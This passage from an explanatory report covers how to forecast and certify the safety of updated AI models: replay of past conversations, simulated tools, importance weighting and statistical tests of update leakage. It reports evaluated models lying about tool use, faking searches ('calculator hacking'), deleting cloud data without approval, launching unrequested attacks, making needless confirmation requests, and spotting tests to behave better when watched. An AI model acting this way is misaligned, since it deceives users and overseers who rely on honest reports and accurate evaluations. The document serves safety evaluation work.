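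Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that some of this was a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the raw text from running. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed, more than in March. The paper's first draft had also tested only prime numbers, which made the decline in arithmetic look like a fall from 98% to 2%.

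The criticism is fair as a point about the model's ability, but the failures were real for an operator whose agent runs the code directly. For that operator, a certificate based on the March version would have been wrong by more than 40 percentage points. The cause of the failures affects the repair, because an engineer can strip formatting marks with a line of code but would have to replace a model that had become worse at programming.

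### Does a more capable model fail less often?

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences that AISI built to test hackers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break in, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

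Safety results did not consistently improve or worsen as capability increased. From Sol to Astra, unrequested attacks in AISI's scenarios became more common and successful jailbreaks rarer. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, most alignment scores stayed about the same while jailbreak resistance declined. In Anthropic's line, the attack rate rose to 60% and then fell almost to zero, though Mythos 5.1 was probably not much worse at hacking than Mythos 5. Size and price were also poor predictors of safety results among the seven models under Bhardwaj's financial contract.

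General capability therefore doesn't predict whether the failure rate will rise or fall, and it is only a loose guide to the size of the change. It most clearly affects failures that take skill. Weak models that attempt harm can pass a test for years because they never get far enough to cause it, and a stronger successor with the same tendencies will then suddenly fail. Skill matters much less for failures such as complying with a jailbreak, which depend more on how the developer trained the model and where it set the refusal boundary. The evidence for this is thin, since it covers two developers and mostly one kind of attack. In this small sample, one update multiplied the failure rate by seven and another divided it by about two hundred, and an operator could not have predicted which to expect from the model's name or benchmark scores.

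## Forecasting a new model's failures from old conversations

AISI chose its scenarios because they tempt an agent to misbehave, so the results don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that rate before a release by giving the new model conversations that users had with the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

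### Old questions and new answers

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model and remove identifying details. They keep everything that came before each message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
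4. A grading model, with fixed instructions for each listed kind, labels every reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Replay therefore keeps the inputs from old conversations and uses the new model to regenerate the outputs. Those inputs include the old model's earlier replies, which the new model might not have written, and the new model adds only one reply after them. For the care robot, an operator could give the new model last month's instructions and use the user layer to evaluate the plans, since that layer needs no sensor data.

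Williams and colleagues made OpenAI's forecasts using only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. They left out business customers, file attachments and programs that call the model directly. Most companies that run agents are in the excluded groups, so they would have to replay their own logs.

### Forecast and observed rates

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows eight of them, in flagged replies per 100,000.

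| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

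OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so if the true rate were 10, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The forecast correctly showed that lying about tools would triple. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser but acts as if it had run a search. The real rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast.

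OpenAI's usual alternative to replay is an adversarial set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases covered by both methods, the real rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92%), and the adversarial set did so in 7 (54%). Three of the adversarial set's six errors were ties, because none of the models had failed any of its extremism prompts. These ties reflect a real weakness, since a fixed test that every model passes can't detect a change, but 13 cases are a small sample.

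Replay did not beat an even simpler forecast, which assumes each rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

OpenAI registered one set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved its software and registered a second set, shown in the table, on 20 April, before the team had looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not significantly outperform the adversarial prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did so narrowly (p = 0.047), after the team had corrected an error in the comparison, and Williams and colleagues do not treat that result as confirmation.

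### Where the forecasts missed

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and inputs were the same as in real use, so any systematic difference in the rates had to come from the replay software. The software caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With perfect software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

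A confidence interval doesn't account for errors of this kind. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three flags in 200,000 replies, and the usual 95% upper limit for three flags is 3.9 per 100,000. The observed rate was nine times that limit. A larger sample would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value. A forecast from replay is therefore not enough to certify the deployed model without a bound on the difference between replay and use.

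Comparing two simulated rates removes part of this error. GPT-5.2's real harassment rate was 56.0, but replay estimated it at 37.6. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, which is 35% below GPT-5.2's real rate but only 3% below its simulated rate. The real rate rose by 13%, so the comparison between simulated rates was much closer. This is a reason to certify the difference between two models instead of each model's rate.

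OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulated replies from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It predicts that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40%, from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%. The replay software's median error, measured on GPT-5.5, was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. OpenAI had earlier forecast GPT-5.5's failures by replaying GPT-5.4 conversations with it, but then changed the software so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the outcomes. An operator who wants to check its own forecasts should keep the old measuring software until it has measured the outcomes.

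OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even a sample of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

Auditors outside the company can replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. They correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time. Old public data can therefore rank models roughly, but it can't give a rate precise enough for a safety claim.

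### After the first different action

Replay is much harder for agents because an old log can be used only until the new agent acts differently from the old one. If the old agent opened a file and the new one lists the folder instead, the log doesn't contain the result of that action.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon a new model departs from a recorded run, using agents that repair software. Gonuguntla stopped runs partway, rebuilt the state of the computer, and let a different model continue, or the same model in control runs. When the switch came 30% of the way through, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% of runs if the larger model took over and 77% if the smaller one did, compared with 35% and 6% in the corresponding controls. On average, the larger model matched only 3% of the remaining recorded steps before the first difference, and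 the smaller one 8%. When the switch came at 70%, these shares were 34% and 39%.

These shares somewhat overstate the problem because Gonuguntla counted any change in a command's text as a difference, even when both commands would have returned the same information. But predictions from the logs were also poor for outcomes. In the five cases where either the logged run or the real run succeeded, the log-based prediction was wrong every time, while a rule that always predicted failure would have been right twice. Five cases is a small sample, and a stronger pair of models might give a different result, since both of these were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks.

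Web agents diverge just as fast. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed an agent's chosen first action from its list of options and let the same model continue. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, and the word overlap between their pages was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Gonuguntla avoided the problem by running the new model in a fresh copy of the computer. This is the best solution when a copy is possible, and her copies returned the same result codes as the original recordings for 99.99% of repeated commands. However, some settings, such as a care home with its residents, cannot be copied, and an untested agent should not be run on live customer accounts.

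### Simulated tools and simulated users

OpenAI instead uses a language model to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only network services. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the two apart.

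The judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for sessions with that model, the simulated version won 42% of the time. A realistic answer can also be wrong in a way that matters for safety, such as reporting that a file has been deleted when the real system would have refused to delete it.

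Replay with simulated tools has nevertheless produced one successful forecast about agents, that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI then saw an increase similar in size to the predicted one in its employees' real use. The company does not state the rates in its text, and some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of Sol itself, which made the test easier.

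Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also used replay to compare Sol and Astra on employees' coding tasks. The flag counts therefore weight each situation by how often it occurred in past use, and provide little information about rare situations such as AISI's security exercises.

A simulator can rely more heavily on recordings. The one described in *Firefly* (2026) returns the recorded result when a call has the same meaning as an earlier one, adapts the result when a minor detail differs, and otherwise reports an error. Of the responses the agent received, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones. Reporting an error keeps the simulator from inventing results for unfamiliar actions, but the tester never learns what those actions would have done. In failed runs, two thirds of the calls differed substantially from those in the reference solution, so the recordings are probably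 least useful for the runs that a safety tester most needs to understand.

Simulated tools can also affect the grading. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. It missed 12.5% of failures in both settings.

The user's recorded replies stop fitting too. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) build a simulated user from a recorded coding session by extracting what the person wanted and what made them object. If the person had complained about a premature change to the code, the simulated user complains only when the new agent makes the same mistake. Its replies scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, and 45 when it had to write three in a row. Another simulator, which followed a script of the person's messages, scored almost as well, at 51 and 40. But in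 96% of its replays it at least once accepted whatever the agent did or told it to continue, compared with 6% for the new simulator. A user's objections are a safeguard, so a passive simulated user can make an agent look more dangerous than it would be in practice. The new simulator, however, requested extra work that the real person had never asked for, such as another check, in about half of its replays.

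### Re-weighting old runs

Importance weighting needs no simulator. It leaves the old runs as they are and changes how much each one counts. A run's weight is the probability that the new model would have taken the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old model would:

w = [P_new(a₁) / P_old(a₁)] × [P_new(a₂) / P_old(a₂)] × … × [P_new(a_T) / P_old(a_T)].

Each probability is conditional on the run up to that point. The tools and surroundings respond to a given action in the same way no matter which model took it, so their probabilities cancel. To estimate the new failure rate, the tester adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs.

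The robot in the earlier example waits for people in the corridor 95% of the time with its old model and 70% with the new one. If the robot meets people once per run, a run in which it waited has a weight of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.737, and a run in which it drove on has a weight of 0.30/0.05, or 6. In 1,000 old runs, the 950 in which the robot waited now count as 700 and the 50 in which it drove on count as 300, which matches the new model's 70/30 split.

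The cost is a less precise estimate, because a few runs now carry much of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 1,000² / (950 × 0.737² + 50 × 6²) = 432.

One meeting reduces 1,000 runs to the equivalent of 432, a factor of 2.32. If the model decides independently at each meeting, every further meeting divides that number by 2.32. The next table compares this with a smaller change, in which the new model waits 90% of the time.

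| Meetings per run | Effective runs, new model waits 70% | Effective runs, new model waits 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 432 | 950 |
| 2 | 186 | 903 |
| 5 | 15 | 774 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 599 |

With the larger change and ten meetings per run, the 1,000 old runs are worth less than one new run. The new model drives on at least three times in 62% of its runs, but the old model did so in only about 12 of its 1,000. Those 12 runs must represent most of the new model's behavior, while the 599 runs in which the old model always waited each get a weight of only 0.05. Re-weighting the care robot's easy and hard plans did not have this problem because it used one ratio per run instead of ten.

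With the smaller change, the method still works after ten steps, so it may be useful for short runs after a light fine-tune, but 50 steps would leave only 77 effective runs. Gonuguntla argues that importance weighting would fail for her agents, which took up to 50 steps and often disagreed at the first. Some variants add a learned prediction of each run's outcome, which makes the estimate steadier but can introduce the predictor's errors.

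No weighting of old conversations can help if the old model never took the action being studied. In AISI's ten hardest scenarios, for example, only GPT-6 Astra asked the operator for permission, so the older models' logs don't show what happens after such a request.

### Models that recognise a test

A new set of runs can also give the wrong rate if the model recognises the test and holds back, as the later Anthropic models may have done in AISI's scenarios. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In the simplest case, a model that recognises a share a of its tests never misbehaves in those, and

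measured rate = (1 − a) × rate when it suspects nothing.

Suppose the old and new models both fail in 10% of real runs, where neither suspects a test, and never fail a test they recognise. If the old model recognises 20% of its tests and the new one 80%, their measured failure rates are 8% and 2%. The update appears to have cut failures by three quarters, although the failure rate in real use is the same.

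A model can come to recognize tests more often without being trained to do so. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a stage of o3's training that contained no alignment exercises. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Earlier experiments with the finished o3 had shown that such thoughts changed how often it misbehaved.

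Replay gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, because the conversations are real. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. They also searched the model's reasoning for mentions of graders or oversight, which appeared in 62 to 76% of alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure, the replayed rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

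This is good evidence for ordinary chat with GPT-5.2. It is weaker evidence for agents, because a simulated tool can reveal that the agent is being tested, as AISI's simulated tools often did to Astra. However, OpenAI's simulator can draw on the original session and a copy of the real system, while AISI's had neither.

A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios tests whether a model will falsify a log. Between the end of that training stage and release, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or had only stopped mentioning the oversight.

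Written reasoning also matters for the forecasts because OpenAI's graders use it to detect deception and similar behaviour. On WildChat, hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for these categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase was not statistically significant. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the grader misses more of the new model's deception than the old model's, replay will show a drop in deception that users don't experience.

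## Certifying the difference between two models

An operator who holds a valid certificate for an old model can sometimes keep it and certify only how much worse the new model is. Suppose that an agent has a guard, a model that allows or denies each plan, and that the guard gives the wrong verdict on at most 2% of plans. The provider releases a new version, and a test shows that its error rate is less than 1 percentage point higher. Then

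new rate = old rate + increase < 2% + 1% = 3%.

If each statement has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%, even if the errors are related. The 3% bound therefore holds with 95% confidence.

### What the old bound saves

The old bound must cover the same population of plans as the new test and count the same errors. Splitting the allowed error probability between the two also loosens the old bound. A record of 149 clean runs supports a bound of 2% at 95% confidence but only 2.4% at 97.5%, so the operator may have to recalculate the old bound before adding anything to it.

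Comparing the new guard with the old one saves labels, which here are people's judgements of whether a verdict is right. If the new guard errs on 1.5% of plans, a tester who ignores the old certificate has to label about 650 plans for an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3%. A comparison can require no labels, because the tester only checks whether the two guards agree. If they give the same verdict on 368 plans in a row, the tester can conclude with 97.5% confidence that they differ on less than 1% of plans. Their error rates then differ by less than 1 point, whichever guard is right when they disagree. This argument relies on a fresh comparison as well as the old system's good record.

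### Why repeated looks spoil an ordinary interval

Operators seldom make such a comparison just once, on a sample of fixed size. They run the new model on live inputs in the background, check its judgments every day, and release it when the results seem good enough. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid under this routine.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated updates that changed exactly 2% of decisions, so that any certificate of "less than 2%" would be false. They recalculated an ordinary 95% upper limit after every five inputs and stopped as soon as it fell below 2%, or after 20,000 inputs. This produced a false certificate in 33% of the simulations, compared with 4.4% when they checked only once, at the end. Repeated checks raise the error rate because each one is another chance for the limit to fall below 2% by luck, and a single such result ends the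 test with a certificate.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, constructed so that with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. It can be understood through betting. A gambler starts with one euro and bets on whether the next decision will change, at odds that would be fair if the true rate of change were p. If the rate is p, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler's fortune ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 euros at any time is therefore evidence against p at the 95% level. After each observation, the interval consists of all the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 euros.

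Usama and Qadir's gambler spreads the stake evenly over all possible rates. After t decisions without a change, the fortune won against p is

1 / [(t + 1) × (1 − p)^t].

For p = 2%, it passes 20 at t = 451. A tester who fixes the number of inputs in advance needs only 149, so the freedom to stop at any time triples the number of inputs needed in this case. Most of the increase comes from not knowing which rate to bet on. If the tester names the tolerance in advance, the gambler can put the whole stake on rates below it, and 172 unchanged decisions are enough.

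The table shows how many inputs a typical simulated audit needed before it certified "less than 2%", with a look after every five inputs.

| True rate of changed decisions | Ordinary limit, recalculated | Confidence sequence | Test for a tolerance named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 455 | 175 |
| 1% | 390 | 2,340 | 1,070 |
| 1.5% | 1,030 | 10,350 | 5,310 |
| 2% (false certificates) | 33% | 0.05% | 3.3% |

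The number of inputs needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the tolerance. An operator who expects a rate of 1.5% would do better to certify a tolerance of 3% than to wait for the thousands of inputs needed to certify 2%.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds a complete procedure for approving updates, called DISCERN, on the observation that two models can differ in their errors only where they differ in their answers. Let the loss be the cost of an answer, between 0 and B. When both models give the same answer to an input, they incur the same loss, and the difference is zero. When they disagree, the difference is at most B. If they disagree on a share ρ of inputs, the average loss can therefore rise by at most

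B × ρ.

If every error counts as 1, then B = 1 and the bound equals the disagreement rate. If wrongly denying a plan counts as 1 and wrongly allowing one counts as 10, then B = 10, and the disagreement rate must be a tenth as high to meet the same tolerance.

In the unlabelled tier of DISCERN, both models process live inputs, and the software keeps a confidence sequence for the rate at which they disagree. As soon as B times the sequence's upper bound falls below the tolerance ε, the operator can approve the update without labelling anything.

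If the models disagree too often for that, the operator moves to the labelled tier, in which people label a random sample of the disagreements. Suppose the old and new guards differ on 400 of 10,000 plans, and people label 100 of the 400. They find that the new guard was wrong in 46 cases and the old one in 54. Each labelled case stands for four disagreements, so the estimated change in the error rate is

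(46 − 54) × 4 / 10,000 = −0.32 percentage points.

An ordinary 97.5% upper confidence limit is about +0.46 points, well below a tolerance of 1 point. DISCERN instead uses a confidence sequence, which is wider but lets the operator stop at any time. It approves the update when the upper end is below ε and raises an alarm when the lower end is above zero.

Some disagreements can be sampled more often than others, for example by having a language model pick out suspicious cases. Every disagreement must still have some minimum chance of being labelled, and each label's weight must reflect the chance it had. A bad choice of cases then wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the certificate. However, the choice must not depend on the outcome. If staff label a case because a resident complained about it, bad outcomes will be overrepresented, and the weights cannot correct for that.

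### How many labels a comparison needs

If the old and new guards disagree on a share ρ of inputs, and the new guard's overall error rate is higher by ε, then which guard is wrong in a disagreement is like the toss of a biased coin. With ρ = 10% and ε = 1%, the new guard would be wrong in 55% of the disagreements and the old one in 45%. The number of disagreements the tester must label to distinguish this coin from a fair one is proportional to 1 over the square of the bias, which is (ρ/ε)². Balachandran proves that no valid procedure can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. A tester who labels inputs without first checking whether the guards disagree needs a number of labels proportional to ρ/ε², which is larger by a factor of 1/ρ, because most of those labels go to inputs where the guards agree, and these contain no information about the difference.

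The constant is easy to calculate for a test of fixed size. The next table gives the approximate number of labels needed, if the two guards are equally good, for an 80% chance of showing at 97.5% confidence that the increase is below 1 point.

| Disagreement rate | Labels on disagreements only | Labels spread over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31 | 1,570 |
| 5% | 196 | 3,920 |
| 10% | 785 | 7,850 |
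| 20% | 3,140 | 15,700 |

In the example above, testing the new guard directly, without using the old bound, took about 650 labels. Comparing the two guards therefore takes fewer labels only when they disagree on less than about 9% of plans. Above that rate, the operator should test the new guard by itself, without relying on the old certificate.

### DISCERN's results

Balachandran tested the procedure on 785 pairs of an old and an updated model. In 715 pairs, the updated part was a small classifier that works on features from a fixed network. The other 70 pairs were fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which classified film reviews or news articles. He had the correct answers for a large pool of inputs, so he knew the true difference for every pair. He could then replay the inputs in random order to see how the procedure would have performed.

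With a tolerance of 1 point, DISCERN certified the update without any labels in 56% of 1,672 replayed audits of harmless updates. In the 163 audits where the models disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, it needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the labels were spread over all inputs. In the main experiment, it also raised the alarm in 651 of 660 replayed audits of updates that made a model at least 2 points worse, and raised no false alarms. For the fine-tuned language models, it detected such updates in about 92% of the replayed audits.

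The 56% reflects the choice of updates as much as the method. Most of the harmless updates were very small, such as retraining with a different random seed or storing the weights with fewer digits, and the typical disagreement for each kind was between 0 and about 0.3%. An engineer's description of an update is a poor substitute for the test. One of the harmful updates, halving the rank of the classifier's weights, is an efficiency measure like storing them with fewer digits, but it typically lowered accuracy by 14 points.

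The labelled tier was also less efficient than the theory suggests. The number of labels rose in proportion to the disagreement rate, by about 200 per percentage point, because a fixed overhead in the confidence sequence outweighed the part that grows with the square of that rate. At 10% disagreement, this would mean about 2,000 labels, more than twice the number in the table. The increase of 200 labels per point also implies that both models had to process at least 20,000 inputs. A chatbot receives that many in minutes, but a care robot given 50 instructions a day would need more than a year.

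Over such a period the inputs may well drift. When Balachandran simulated sudden shifts in the mix of inputs, the confidence sequence missed the running average of the difference in about 16% of streams. With a restart every 2,000 inputs, it missed in 6.5% of the windows between restarts, still slightly above the nominal 5%.

### Updates that are meant to change some decisions

DISCERN's unlabelled tier suits updates that should change nothing, but many updates are meant to change something. If the care home begins to let the robot deliver medicines, it will want the guard to decide differently about plans that involve medicines and exactly as before about all others. Usama and Qadir propose a certificate that decisions about the other plans have stayed the same. It depends on a "declared change envelope", the set of inputs that the update is supposed to affect. Regulators in some fields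 already accept changes that a developer has declared in advance.

Before training, the developer describes this envelope, the update's declared scope, and publishes a hash of the description, a short code that won't match if anyone edits the text. After training, the tester runs the old and new models on ordinary inputs, discards those inside the declared scope, and measures leakage, the share of the remaining decisions that changed. A confidence sequence, or the test for a tolerance named in advance, then shows whether leakage is below, say, 5%. This needs no labels, because the tester only checks whether each decision changed.

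The developer has to fix the scope before measuring what the update changed, because they could otherwise define it to include whatever had changed and report zero leakage. The scope also has to be small, because a developer who declares that the update may affect everything will pass the test no matter what changed.

Leakage separates two effects that an overall disagreement rate mixes together. If the scope contains a share m of all inputs, then

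overall change = m × (change inside the scope) + (1 − m) × leakage.

In one of Usama and Qadir's experiments, a model learned a new rule for filing news articles. The rule's scope covered 8.9% of inputs, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions within it. Those changes alone amount to 2.1% of all decisions, so DISCERN's unlabelled tier could not have certified a tolerance of 2% even if the update had changed nothing outside the scope.

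Labels would not have solved the problem either, because changes for better and worse can cancel out in an average. Training a model on medical questions raised its average accuracy across all other subjects by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of its answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong. A guard's overall error rate could similarly stay the same while its errors shifted from harmless plans to dangerous ones.

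### Where the changes went

Usama and Qadir measured leakage on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas, where a model's decision is the option it ranks highest. The table covers three narrow updates to two models. The last column gives results for when the developers also used a training method called anchoring.

| Model | Update | Decisions changed inside the scope | Share of all changes that fell inside | Leakage | Leakage with anchoring |
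|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical questions | 22.1% | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Legal questions | 24.2% | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News filing rule | 23.7% | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical questions | 23.8% | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Legal questions | 35.9% | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | News filing rule | 25.4% | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

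In all updates of this type, only about 7 to 36% of the changed decisions were within the declared scope. No update without anchoring could qualify for even a 5% certificate.

The filing rule, which moved science and technology news into the business category, leaked most because the models had learned to prefer the letter C, whatever the question. In the training data, business was always option C and science was always option D. Shuffling the options reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, which is still about eleven times the rate at which the unchanged model disagrees with itself.

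A language model that judged how well each input matched the update's stated purpose did about as well as chance at predicting which out-of-scope decisions would change. For the medical and legal updates, the closeness of the old decision was a much better predictor. Let g be the gap between the probabilities that the old model gave to its two most likely answers. Usama and Qadir prove that the decision can change only if the new model's probabilities have moved by at least g²/2, measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Changing an answer that led by 90% to 5% requires a divergence of at least 0.36, compared with 0.0008 for one that led by 48% to 44%. In the experiments, the medical and legal updates changed more than half of the near-ties and well under 1% of the clearest decisions. For a guard, this means that an update mostly affects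 borderline plans, so an operator who can test only a few hundred plans should include many borderline ones.

Anchoring directly limits this divergence during training. The developer also gives the model unlabelled questions in the deployment format and penalises any movement away from the old model's probabilities. With anchoring at a suitable strength, all six updates in the table could be certified at 5% leakage after 200 to 1,750 inputs, and Qwen's filing rule could be certified at 2%. The certificates held up when Usama and Qadir retrained the models and audited them on questions they had set aside. The large intended changes survived, but Qwen lost part of its small gain in medicine. Anchoring also preserves the old model's mistakes along with its correct answers, which limits its use as a safety measure. Only whoever trains the model can apply it, so an operator who buys a finished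 update can measure its leakage but cannot reduce it.

### From leakage to a failure rate

A leakage certificate limits how far the old failure rate can have moved outside the scope, by the same argument as before. Inside the scope, the tester needs new labels. Together they give

new rate ≤ m × (new limit inside) + (1 − m) × (old limit outside + leakage).

Suppose that plans with medicines make up 10% of all plans, that a fresh test limits the guard's error rate on them to 5%, and that the old limit for all other plans is 2%. With certified leakage of 5%, the new overall limit is

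0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × (2% + 5%) = 6.8%.

This is more than three times the old limit, even though nothing suggests that the guard has become worse. With 2% leakage, the limit would be 4.1%. The operator can lower the limit by having people label a sample of the leaked decisions, as in DISCERN, because some of the changes will be improvements.

Much lower leakage is hard to certify because a model's decisions can vary even when the model is unchanged. Grouping requests differently changed between 0.4% and 1.2% of multiple-choice decisions, depending on the model. An operator who needs to show that the increase is below half a percentage point cannot do so by counting changed decisions alone.

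An average over all plans can also hide a complete change in a small group. Usama and Qadir used anchoring when they trained a model to accept 400 false statements as true. Its overall leakage was only 5.3%, but about nine out of ten of its answers changed on related questions about facts that the training should have left alone. If night-time plans make up 3% of a robot's work, the guard could change its verdict on every one of them and still pass a test that allows 5% leakage. Each group that matters needs its own certificate, with a share of the total permitted error.

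### Error budgets over many updates

Every certificate carries some chance of error, and an operator who issues one for each update will eventually issue a false one. Balachandran's remedy is a budget for the whole series. If the k-th update receives an error probability of

5% × 6 / (π² × k²),

the probabilities add up to 5% however many updates follow. The first update may use 3.04% and the tenth 0.03%. The additional cost is moderate, because the number of inputs grows only with the logarithm of the error probability. With no disagreements, a fixed-size test for the tenth update needs about 2.3 times as many inputs as one for the first.

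The budget limits false certificates, but small declines that are correctly certified can still add up. An update that raises the error rate by 0.9 points passes a test with a tolerance of 1 point, and ten such updates would raise a guard's error rate from 2% to 11% without a single false certificate. Statisticians call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. The budget rules out only declines that exceed a stated tolerance, although Balachandran says it rules out bio-creep. The operator therefore also needs a limit on the total increase in the error rate across updates.

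Comparing each new model with the one that holds the original certificate, instead of with its immediate predecessor, avoids much of the accumulation. Usama and Qadir applied four anchored updates in sequence to Qwen. The four certified limits added up to a total change of at most 12.0% outside all the declared scopes, while a direct comparison of the first and last models certified at most 5.2%. The actual change was 4.3%. The direct comparison is tighter because successive updates often change the same borderline decisions, and a later update can reverse an earlier change. If each update had leakage of 5%, the sum of the limits would reach 100% after 20 updates, making it useless as a bound.

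Each audit should also use fresh inputs. If an operator selects the best of several candidates on one set of inputs, trains the next version from that candidate and audits it on the same set, the inputs have influenced the model they are supposed to test. When a single audit compares several candidates, dividing the error probability among them corrects for the selection, but over a long series of audits the correction becomes very large.

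### Certifying a region of weights

The methods above test an update after training. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) certifies updates in advance. Its method searches for a region around the model's current weights in which every setting of the weights meets a requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. Any update that stays within the region therefore meets the requirement, whatever data or training method produced it. If an update would leave the region, the software moves the weights back to the nearest point inside.

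In the simplest version, the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. The software calculates what range of outputs the whole box could produce for each test example and counts the example as an error if any output in that range would be wrong. The result is a worst case for the entire box. Since the examples are only a sample, the tester must also add a margin. For N examples and 95% confidence, it is

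√(log(20) / 2N),

or about 3.9 points for 1,000 examples. Even if the box produced no errors at all, certifying an error rate of 2% would take about 3,750 examples.

Such a proof would be ideal for an operator who updates a model every week, because no update would need a new audit for that requirement. But the calculated ranges widen with every layer, and for a deep model they soon include almost any output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers and on single-layer classifiers that received text features from a fixed language model. A guard could be built as a single layer on top of a fixed language model, and its operator could then retrain that layer within the box. Replacing the language model would end the guarantee, because the box contains settings for the old model's features, and the new model produces different ones.

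### A new checker and a new planner

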